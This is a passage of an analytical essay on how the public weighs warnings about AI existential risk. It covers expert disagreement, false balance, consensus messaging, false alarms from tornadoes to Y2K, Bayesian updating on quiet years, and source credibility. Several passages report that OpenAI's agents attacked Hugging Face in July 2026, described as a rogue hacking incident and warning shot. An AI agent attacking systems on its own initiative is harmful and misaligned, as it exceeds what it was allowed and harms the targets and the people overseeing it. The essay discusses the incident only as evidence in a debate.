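Dieckmann and colleagues wrote 56 forecasts like those people see in the news, on subjects from crime and terrorism to the economy and climate change. Each of 342 Americans rated how much experts disagreed about seven of the forecasts and how far several possible reasons for the disagreement applied. People who scored lower on tests of reasoning and number skills associated greater disagreement only with incompetence, while those who scored higher associated it with complexity, randomness and expert bias. People who said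 they knew a fair amount about a subject associated it with bias alone.

In the higher-scoring group, bias counted for about as much as complexity, so it is too simple to say, as some summaries do, that educated people blame the difficulty of the question while less educated people blame the experts. Among the lower scorers, incompetence explained only 11% of the variation in perceived disagreement, which leaves most of it unexplained. The ratings did not differ significantly between forecasts for the next six months and forecasts for the next 50 years. This gives little reason to hope that people will be more forgiving when AI researchers disagree about the distant future.

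Other research casts doubt on the role of education. *Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019) reviews a Finnish study of food additives that found nearly the opposite pattern, in which educated people tended to explain disagreement by self-interest and less educated people by the difficulty of getting scientific knowledge. In another American study, education made no difference. Dieckmann and Johnson's own results suggest that people's explanations depend more on their attitudes, including their politics, general trust in science and readiness to believe in conspiracies, than on what they know. Teaching people more about AI may therefore do little to persuade them that the experts' disagreement is honest.

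When experts disagree, people take the critic's field into account. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), 320 participants across three experiments read short news items in which a scientist made a claim and someone else disputed it. The critic worked either in the relevant field or in a different one, for example as a microbiologist instead of an evolutionary ecologist. In all three experiments, people trusted the original scientist more, and believed the claim more, when the critic came from a different field. A critic's vested interest, such as working for a maker of weight-loss pills, made some difference to students but very little to the other two groups. Every item included a critic, so the experiments cannot show how much the criticism itself reduced trust and belief.

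With AI risk, it is harder to say which field is the wrong one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. A survey taken at one time cannot show that the calm experts are less concerned because they have not studied the question, though a worried reader may conclude this. People who are already worried are also more likely to take up AI safety.

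### One expert from each side

A journalist who wants to be fair may quote one expert from each side, even when nearly all experts agree. Critics call this false balance. The best-known evidence of it is a 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff of 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was natural. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, and only 6% presented that contribution alone. Maxwell Boykoff later found that by 2005 and 2006 American newspapers' coverage had come to reflect the scientists' view.

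Counting articles does not show what readers came to believe, and early experiments on readers' beliefs had mixed results. One obvious remedy for false balance is to quote both sides but also report how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016) tested this remedy in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*

In one of his experiments, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economic policy and saw the actual percentages of leading economists on a panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists were nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two, such as whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs,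 where 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. Some participants, chosen at random, also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

When experts agreed almost unanimously on a statement, the two comments clearly reduced how much agreement people perceived, even though the correct percentages were on the same screen. These readers were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for statements that divided experts. Whether people saw the percentages or the comments first did not affect how much agreement they perceived.

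Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. People estimated the overall scores of ten unnamed films from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews each had received. Those who also read extracts from the best and worst reviews were worse at separating acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations across three experiments. The effect was largest when people had to rate each extract, which made them pay attention to it.

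Koehler suggests several reasons. Readers may fail to allow for how he chose the comments, even though he explained this to them. Two opposing quotes may also make the midpoint between them seem a natural guess, or leave people feeling unsure. He used films and economic questions on which most people have no strong views, and he acknowledges that someone with a firm opinion may find it easier to dismiss a lone dissenter.

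AI researchers are divided on existential risk, much more like economists on the minimum wage than on the carbon tax. Koehler's results therefore suggest that quoting one worried and one calm expert would not greatly distort how much agreement readers perceive, because there is little agreement to begin with. The quotes could still mislead readers about what most researchers think. If a journalist quotes Ng, who calls the idea of AI wiping out humanity ridiculous, alongside Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts the chance at 70%, readers may picture two opposing camps and overlook the many researchers whose estimates lie in between.

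False balance is a greater danger on narrower questions with clear answers. Ng said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents revealed engineering problems that companies can solve, but he did not deny that the attack happened. A report that treated the attack itself as a matter of opinion would create a dispute that does not exist.

### Telling people that experts agree

Climate change campaigners have tried telling people directly how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. According to the *Consensus Handbook* (2024), people think on average that about 67% agree, when the true figure is 97%. Only 13% of Americans know that it is above 90%.

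Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how correcting this mistake could change opinion. Suppose someone reads that 97% of climate scientists agree. She raises her estimate of how many agree, which makes her more confident that climate change is real and caused by people. She then worries more, and her belief and worry make her more willing to support public action. Her higher estimate is the "gateway" to the other changes. In their 2015 experiment with 1,104 Americans, messages about the consensus raised people's estimates of it by about 13 percentage points.

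The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data and argued that the messages had done little else. People who read them were hardly more worried, or more supportive of action, than people who had not. The experimenters had randomly assigned only the message, so the evidence for the later steps came from correlations between people's answers. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the message affects support indirectly, through the other beliefs. Both could be right, because a real effect can shrink at each step until hardly any of it reaches support for policy, which is what a campaigner for a new law needs.

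The largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media, and randomly gave them the 97% message, an extended version of it or an unrelated text. The table compares people who read the 97% message with those who read the unrelated text. The last column converts each effect into the share of the unrelated-text group that a typical reader of the message would score above, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, the share would be 50%.

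| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Typical reader scores above |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 51% |

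The effects shrink in the order the gateway model predicts, though the experiment did not test the chain of steps. It found strong evidence of an effect on the two beliefs, moderate evidence of an effect on worry, and weak evidence against a direct effect on support for action. Earlier research had produced similar results. Two pooled analyses found an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement and about 0.1 on people's own attitudes. One of them found that messages of this general kind had no effect on policy support, although some American experiments have found an effect.

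The method may still be useful. Participants read the message only once, and a small effect from one sentence can matter if millions of people see it. Participants were also unusually well educated and already guessed that about 85% of climate scientists agreed, which left little to correct. The message did not backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. These groups corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because they had started further off.

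### One survey, two headlines

The extended message in the 27-country test added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and it produced no more worry or support for action than the 97% message alone. This may be because people already had a roughly accurate idea of that figure. It may also be because 88% is too low to be convincing, since earlier studies found that even a little perceived dissent weakens consensus messages. AI researchers are much more divided than that about existential risk, so nobody could honestly present their views as a consensus.

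A journalist could report the latest AI Impacts survey under the headline "Over half of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more". Another could write "Most AI researchers think catastrophe unlikely". A breakdown of the answers shows that both headlines would be correct.

| Researcher's estimate | Share of researchers | Fits "10% or more"? | Fits "unlikely"? |
|---|---|---|---|
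| Below 10% | 49% | No | Yes |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 25% or more | 26% | Yes | Only if below 50% |

If "unlikely" means less than an even chance, 51% of the researchers fit the first headline and at least 74% fit the second, so at least a quarter fit both. A researcher who answered 15%, for example, believes that disaster is unlikely but that its chance is far higher than anyone would accept for a bridge or an aircraft.

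Someone who skims the first headline may remember that half of all researchers expect a catastrophe, while someone who skims the second may remember that researchers aren't worried. The vague word "catastrophe" makes this worse. The first headline also depends on a convenient threshold. If the journalist had chosen 25%, the majority would have been on the other side.

A fair report would describe the outcome in the survey's own terms, mention that the question set no deadline, identify who answered, and give the spread of answers instead of only those on one side of a threshold. For example: "In a survey answered by about one in ten of the AI researchers invited, roughly half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The rest put it below 10%. The question set no deadline." With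 more space, the report could add the lower estimates from the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which covered only extinction by 2100.

Researchers may agree more about what to do than about the odds. Both sides in that tournament wanted more resources for AI risk. If a large, representative survey found that nearly all AI researchers supported a specific precaution, communicators could honestly tell the public that experts agree on it. The climate experiments suggest that this message would mainly correct people's beliefs about what researchers want, and would do much less to change what people want themselves.

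Experiments that tell participants how much AI experts agree about existential risk are hard to find. As recently as March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* described public understanding of the subject as "an emerging area of study". Researchers could easily test the effect directly by randomly showing people one of the two headlines, the full breakdown or nothing about the survey. They could then ask how much people think AI researchers agree, how likely they think extinction is and which policies they support. Another group could see the breakdown with quotes from one worried and one calm expert, to check whether quoting both sides does little harm when experts are divided.

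## How did the public take earlier warnings, and do false alarms cost belief?

In September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, the political scientist John Mueller published a list of failed prophecies in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. Mueller (2026) recalls that in 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought the world was moving towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* makes a similar argument from older panics about printing presses and radio.

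A disaster can fail to happen because there was never any danger, because people prevented it, or because they were lucky, and such lists don't separate these cases. Four warnings from the past half-century were not followed by the predicted disaster, but for different reasons.

| | Nuclear war, early 1980s | Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Year 2000 bug | Large Hadron Collider, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
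| Who warned | Peace campaigners, doctors and some scientists | The biologists doing the work | Programmers, then firms and governments | A few outsiders, against nearly all physicists |
| What the press did | Covered it heavily, above all around one television film | Paid little attention at first, then ran alarming stories | Built up to a known date for years | Ran jokes and countdowns |
| What the public believed | Most Americans wanted a weapons freeze | Little national polling; sharp local dispute | Fear fell during 1999 | Little polling |
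| What people did | Protests, then an arms treaty in 1987 | A pause, federal rules and a city law | Repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Safety reviews; lawsuits failed |
| How it looked afterwards | No war, but several close calls | No known outbreak; looser rules | Few serious failures; many remember a hoax | No disaster |

### Four quiet endings

The collider was the clearest false alarm, and people could know it was false before the results came in. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had built it to smash protons together, and a few critics feared that the collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in Hawaii to stop it. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, the equivalent of about 100,000 such experimental programmes. The critics had a good objection: a black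 hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 by pointing to the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes.

Many people were reassured when the Large Hadron Collider started up safely on 10 September 2008, while newspapers were joking about the end of the world. But the operators only sent beams around the ring that day and collided nothing. The machine did not reach record collision energies until late 2009 and 2010, after most reporters had moved on. The argument about cosmic rays and dense stars is what ruled out the danger. AI has no equivalent argument, because nature has never produced machines more capable than people and so offers no example of a planet surviving them.

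The warning about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, came before the evidence. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, because a common gut bacterium carrying new genes might spread a disease. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government issued its own rules in 1976.

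That summer, Harvard's plan for a new laboratory caused a public dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Mayor Alfred Vellucci spoke of Frankenstein. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer. The board heard scientists from both sides over several months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal rules, with some extra precautions, and the council made its recommendations law.

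At first, those residents were as poorly placed to judge the experts as anyone is now with AI. But they had months, could question the scientists themselves, and faced a decision about one building in their own city. A pollster can't offer any of these. Later evidence also supported their answer. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health put the genes of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the live bacteria to mice, and found them far less infectious than the virus. Regulators then relaxed the rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see it as an overreaction. Given what the signatories knew in 1974, it was a precaution with little downside, since the pause lasted less than a year.

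The year 2000 bug was harder to judge afterwards. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned of the problem for years before firms and governments began large-scale repairs, which the US Department of Commerce estimated would cost about $100 billion in America alone. The public responded to evidence much as one would hope. During 1999, as companies and agencies reported that they had finished their repairs, the share of Americans who told Gallup they expected major problems fell steeply.

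When little happened on 1 January, many people decided that the experts had made the problem up. But some systems did fail. American intelligence could not use data from several spy satellites for days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for Down's syndrome risk. The sceptics' best evidence is that countries such as Italy, which had spent much less, did not have noticeably more trouble. The economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the money was wasted. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and could use repairs that others had paid for. Both sides may be right about different systems. A bank that found thousands of faulty dates in its code had a real problem, but a small firm that replaced working computers to be safe probably did not.

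Successful prevention leaves little for the public to see. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. If a government forced AI companies to fix a dangerous flaw and nothing went wrong, many people would probably conclude that the flaw had never been dangerous.

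### The war that did not happen

Nuclear war is the closest of the four to AI risk, because it could have killed a large share of humanity and specialists disagreed about how likely it was. In 1982 and 1983, polls regularly found that at least 70% of Americans wanted both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film in which missiles destroy Kansas City.

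Surveys give little support to the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that the film influenced public opinion. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University telephoned Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. Other before-and-after studies suggested that the film affected how much people thought about nuclear war more than what they wanted done about it. Weeks of publicity might have changed some minds before the first interviews. People who favoured a freeze may also have needed no persuading, and people who favoured more missiles may have taken the film as a reason to deter the Soviet Union.

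The film may have mattered more to Ronald Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles, but by then he had also been through a war scare and several meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, so nobody can say how much the film contributed. Policy did not change in the short run, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after the broadcast.

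In late 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and bring freezing temperatures to much of the land. This "nuclear winter" might threaten people far from any explosion. Sagan described it in a mass-circulation Sunday magazine before the paper appeared in a journal, and critics accused him of campaigning. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a better climate model and found much milder cooling. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt harvests in South Asia, but the smoke did not rise high enough, and the failed prediction damaged his credibility. It was not a good enough reason to dismiss nuclear winter altogether, because climate models from 2007 onwards again produced severe and lasting cooling after a large nuclear war, though the amount of smoke is still in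 dispute.

Morgenthau was wrong to call nuclear war inevitable, but the fact that it didn't happen is weaker evidence that it was unlikely. On 26 September 1983, two months before the film, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was faulty. The public did not hear about the incident until the 1990s, so for years the public record made the period look safer than it had been.

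### What repeated false alarms do

In a series of laboratory studies published as a book in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested whether false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings. He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again while he measured their heart rate and other signs of fear. The second threat frightened them less. But the volunteers could only wait, so the studies don't show whether false alarms also make people less likely to protect themselves.

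Machine operators also respond more slowly and less often to an alarm that has frequently been wrong, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Designers cause part of the problem by setting alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity, because they fear missing a real emergency more than annoying the staff.

Tornado warnings offer a way to test the effect of false alarms, because about three in four American warnings are false and the rate varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared the casualties of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, with other factors held constant. Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they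 are more certain, but this gives people less time. Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from shorter notice was about as large as the benefit from fewer false alarms.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked residents within a month of a severe storm whether they had taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher.

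But the same residents hardly noticed the false alarms. Almost 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most areas had a false alarm rate above 50%. A county's actual rate did not predict how frequent its residents thought false alarms were, and their perception did not predict whether they acted. False alarms are unlikely to have discouraged people who didn't know about them, so something else about those counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues ask readers to treat it with caution.

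*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, did not find the effect. Its four surveys covered 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, including many who lived in mobile homes, where tornadoes are most deadly. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they had protected themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to have acted, perhaps because anxious people pay more attention to sirens. The study had few counties with low false-alarm rates for comparison. The average rate was about 88%, and for roughly 30% of participants, every recent tornado warning in their county had been false.

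Hurricane studies have mostly found no effect either. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned people in South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 led to evacuation orders there but struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuations had little influence on what people decided next time, perhaps partly because people don't count every miss as a mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition of a false alarm, many respondents brought up, without prompting, whether the warning had been justified. *False alarms and close calls* similarly argues that official statistics misrepresent how often forecasters are really wrong. For example, a family that sees a tornado pass two miles outside the warned area has good reason to trust the next warning.

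False alarms probably reduce belief in later warnings somewhat, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Laboratory experiments show a fairly clear effect on fear, the evidence on casualties is strong but indirect, and surveys of behaviour give conflicting results.

### Yes-or-no warnings and odds

The experiment most relevant to AI compared the effect of false alarms with the effect of knowing the odds. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000 (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015). Some of the 354 students also had advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance of frost was above a certain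 level.

With these costs, salting pays on average if the chance of frost, $p$, satisfies

$$p \times 5{,}000 > 1{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 20\%.$$

On a night with a 30% chance of frost, good advice is to salt the roads, but seven times out of ten that advice will look like a false alarm. In the version with a normal level of false alarms, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt, or 64%, came before nights without frost. The larger the possible loss relative to the cost of a precaution, the more often a sensible warning will turn out to be unnecessary.

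When the computer gave nine more false alarms, which raised the false alarm rate to 68%, students followed its advice less, trusted it less and earned less. Reducing false alarms slightly below the normal level made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of frost improved both compliance and decisions, and helped more than reducing false alarms. A student who is told there is a 30% chance of frost and then sees none has no reason to think the forecast was wrong.

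Volcanologists have reached a similar view. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people stop complying mainly when they take alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It also contrasts false alarms with failures to evacuate. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated around 70,000 people from the slopes of La Soufrière while scientists argued publicly about the danger. No major eruption followed, but later assessments judged the evacuation justified. In 1985 Colombian officials failed to evacuate the town of Armero before Nevado del Ruiz erupted. More than 20,000 people died, and critics still condemn that failure.

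The opposite approach is to sound as certain as possible. In 2008 officials told people on the Gulf Coast that they faced "certain death" if they stayed for Hurricane Ike. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) notes that 40% of residents stayed despite mandatory evacuation orders. A milder message might have persuaded fewer people to leave, but most of those who stayed survived and learned that the warning had overstated the danger.

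### A siren every spring, or one warning for everyone

Applying these findings to AI takes some care. A family in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year, all from one agency that publishes its error rate. Each warning proves right or wrong within an hour, and going to the basement takes ten minutes. Both the family and the forecasters can therefore learn how far to trust the warnings.

A warning that AI may end humanity concerns one event, so people can't practice judging it as they can with repeated warnings. It has no false-alarm rate, because calculating one requires many warnings with known outcomes. It can't clearly be called a false alarm until it gives a date, and people can tire of the subject long before then, as Downs describes in his cycle of rising and fading attention.

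People also cannot shelter individually from human extinction, so those who believe the warning can only support rules, join a campaign or worry. Some of these rules would be very expensive. The salting formula favours action even at tiny probabilities when everyone could die. But the same reasoning would have required people to stop the collider over almost any doubt, so the probability itself has to be credible.

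The public hears warnings about AI from company heads, academics, campaigners and journalists, some of whom have also made predictions about other subjects, such as spam and Mars. There is no single agency whose record it could follow. When one source is wrong, the public may blame them all or judge each one separately. Research on tornado warnings can't show which, because those warnings all come from the National Weather Service.

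### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug on 8 October 2026, Jones (2026) argues that technology leaders have raised one alarm after another, that "none of that has come to pass", and that citizens no longer know what to believe. Jones considers rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure a real danger, and complains that exaggeration distracts from it. A day later, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made a point about motives, arguing that such warnings help to sell the product.

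Jones's evidence mixes promises with warnings. In 2004 Bill Gates said spam would be gone in two years, and around 2011 Elon Musk said a person would walk on Mars within ten. Both promises failed, which is a reason to discount the next timetable from Gates or Musk, but not to doubt Evan Hubinger, who made neither. Jones also counts the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement among the alarms, but it has no date, so it can never be shown to have failed.

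Some dated predictions about AI do exist, and the people who made them deserve to have them checked.

| Claim | When it falls due | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014: a risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI within five years, ten at most | November 2024 | Missed on most readings, though "seriously dangerous" is vague |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists within five years | 2021 | Missed |
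| Williams, 2026: a 70% chance of extinction within three years without regulation or a slowdown | September 2029 | Not due |
| Coxon, 2026: AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | End of 2030 at the latest | Not due |
| Hubinger, 2026: more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | September 2036 | Not due |

Musk's comment, which he posted on the website Edge and soon deleted, is the closest example here to a false alarm. Hinton's wrong prediction was about the speed of progress, not its dangers, but he also estimates how soon AI might become dangerous, so the error is relevant to how much people should trust those estimates.

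Many people would count GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI withheld the language model in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, and headlines called it "too dangerous to release". Nine months later OpenAI released it in full and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model was very weak by the standards of 2026, and the episode became a standing joke. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* finds that Anthropic, by contrast, had real evidence for holding back Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anyone who dismissed Anthropic's announcement because of the GPT-2 episode would have missed a real danger.

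Both cases concerned misuse, and neither company was predicting extinction. For extinction, critics can only point to warnings that are old or whose predicted date has not yet passed. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* observes that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, disputes Coxon's claim on television that the human species might not be here in five years. He may well be right, but his view is also a forecast, and it can't be checked until those five years have passed.

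### What quiet years are worth

Even before a warning falls due, every year without a catastrophe is some evidence against it. How much depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose the chance of extinction by AI is 10% per decade and is the same every year. The chance of getting through three years is then

$$0.9^{3/10} \approx 0.969,$$

or about 97%. Now take someone who in 2023 was undecided between this view and the view that there is no risk at all, and gave each 50%. On the second view, three quiet years were certain. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the 10% view should now be

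$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.969}{0.5 \times 0.969 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 49\%.$$

She should hardly have changed her mind, because both views predicted almost exactly what she saw. If she started at 50% in 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, twelve quiet years would lower her estimate only to 47%. Getting down to 10% would take about 200 quiet years.

Years without a catastrophe count much more against bolder warnings. If a warning put the danger at 50% per decade, three such years would lower someone's belief in it from 50% to 45%. If nobody regulates or slows AI and humanity is still here in September 2029, someone who had been undecided about Williams's 70% forecast should lower their belief in it from 50% to 23%. People who make frightening forecasts with short deadlines risk being shown wrong, and should get some credit for that.

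Assuming that the risk is the same every year favors the critics. Most people who warn about AI think the danger comes from systems more capable than today's. If so, the years since 2023 were not the dangerous ones, and surviving them is even weaker evidence against the warnings. Some philosophers argue that survivors can learn nothing about the risk from having survived, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. That view is controversial, but here it would only change the answer from 49% back to 50%.

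The three years were not entirely quiet. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". He told Fortune (*OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that people had often dismissed the idea of AI taking unwanted actions on its own as science fiction. If such an incident were twice as likely under the 10% view as under the view that there is no risk of extinction (an invented figure), it would raise the undecided person from 49% to 66%, far outweighing the effect of the quiet. Andrew Ng, who sees only an engineering problem, would say that the incident was about equally likely on either view, in which case it should not move her. Counting quiet years can't settle this disagreement about how likely the incident was on one view relative to the other.

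People are unlikely to do this arithmetic, and their instincts probably reassure them too much. LeClerc cites research in which people who learned about a rare event through repeated experience, instead of reading its probability, treated it as less likely than it was, having mostly seen nothing happen. Near misses can have the same effect. In experiments on hurricanes, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who heard that earlier storms had done no damage became less willing to protect themselves, even when the lack of damage was luck. When the story made clear how nearly someone had been hurt, people became more careful. So the attack on Hugging Face could make the public less worried if people remember it as an escape that the company contained, or more worried if they remember it as one that could have gone much worse.

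Mueller is right on one point, that a warning given as a probability is hard to prove wrong. Morgenthau said that war was certain and was plainly wrong, but someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years can say in 2036 that he was "90 percent right". No single outcome short of extinction could prove him wrong. A larger set of forecasts is easier to test. If a forecaster puts 10% on each of 50 unrelated events and those probabilities are right, about five should happen, and the chance that none do is roughly 1 in 200. Hubinger, Coxon and Marcus could all make such forecasts about smaller AI events over the next year or two, and outsiders could score them long before 2036.

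## Whom do people believe about AI risk, and why?

Few people look up how a forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. When they hear that AI could kill everyone, they ask questions that are quicker to answer, such as whether the speaker knows the subject and what he stands to gain. Psychologists study these judgements as source credibility, which is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and is willing to tell it (trustworthiness).

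Expertise and impartiality don't always go together. The head of an AI company probably knows more about its unreleased models than any outsider, but stands to gain or lose a fortune depending on what people think of them. A neighbour has no reason to mislead anyone about AI, but has no special knowledge of it either.

### Oppenheimer and Pravda

The classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), had students in a Yale history course read short articles on four disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Only the name at the end varied. Some students were led to believe that the submarine article came from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the atomic bomb laboratory, and others that it came from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the class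 considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

The students learned as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, but they were less willing to accept the distrusted sources' conclusions. When an article carried a trusted name, a net 23% of opinions moved towards its view (changes towards it minus changes away), compared with 7% when the name was distrusted.

Hovland and Weiss did not separate expertise from trustworthiness, since Oppenheimer knew more about reactors than Pravda's editors and was also more likely to be honest about them. One result hints that the two affect opinion differently. On the future of cinemas, a film gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions than Fortune magazine, although only 21% of students considered her trustworthy. Perhaps they thought she knew the film business, but with about 30 students in each group, the result may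 have been due to chance.

Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. The net change had fallen to about 12% for them and risen to 14% for the distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources. For more than 20 years afterwards, experimenters could not show a statistically significant rise for a distrusted source alone, and much of the narrowing came from trusted sources becoming less persuasive. A pooled analysis in 2004 found that the rise does occur under some conditions, for example when people read a strong argument first and learn afterwards who made it.

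A warning from a distrusted company head could therefore become somewhat more persuasive as people forget who gave it. But Hovland and Weiss expected this not to happen when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that people recall one whenever they think of the other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic may now be linked that closely with warnings about AI.

People rely on the speaker most when an issue matters little to them. Chaiken (1980) cites evidence that audiences often accept or reject a message because of cues such as the communicator's credibility rather than its content. In her own experiments, students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments, while the others responded to how likeable the speaker was. Since few voters rank AI among their main concerns, many of them probably judge warnings about it by who gives them.

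### Speaking against one's own interest

Even a speaker with a bad reputation can be persuasive if he argues against his own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed students statements about how much power courts should have, and attributed them to a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

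Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained in 1978 why this might work. Listeners can suspect a speaker of knowledge bias (his background has distorted his view of the facts) or reporting bias (he knows the facts but won't state them honestly to this audience). In their experiments, people read a speech that put environmental protection ahead of business interests. When the speaker's background or audience had led them to expect the opposite, they considered him less biased and agreed with him more.

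A company head who says that his own product might kill everyone seems to be speaking against his interest, like a tobacco executive in 1960 admitting that cigarettes cause cancer. Whether this makes him more credible depends on what the audience thinks his interest is. People who assume that fear drives customers away will trust him more, while those who assume that it impresses investors will take the warning as advertising and trust him less. Repetition also weakens the effect, because another warning from Dario Amodei surprises few people. A change of mind by Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the danger, would be far more surprising.

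Researchers who specialise in AI safety face suspicion of knowledge bias, meaning that their experience has skewed their view of the facts. Even if they are entirely honest, they may have spent years mostly among people who share their fears. A speaker can answer doubts about his honesty by giving something up, but that doesn't show that his view of the facts is sound.

### "Why do they keep building?"

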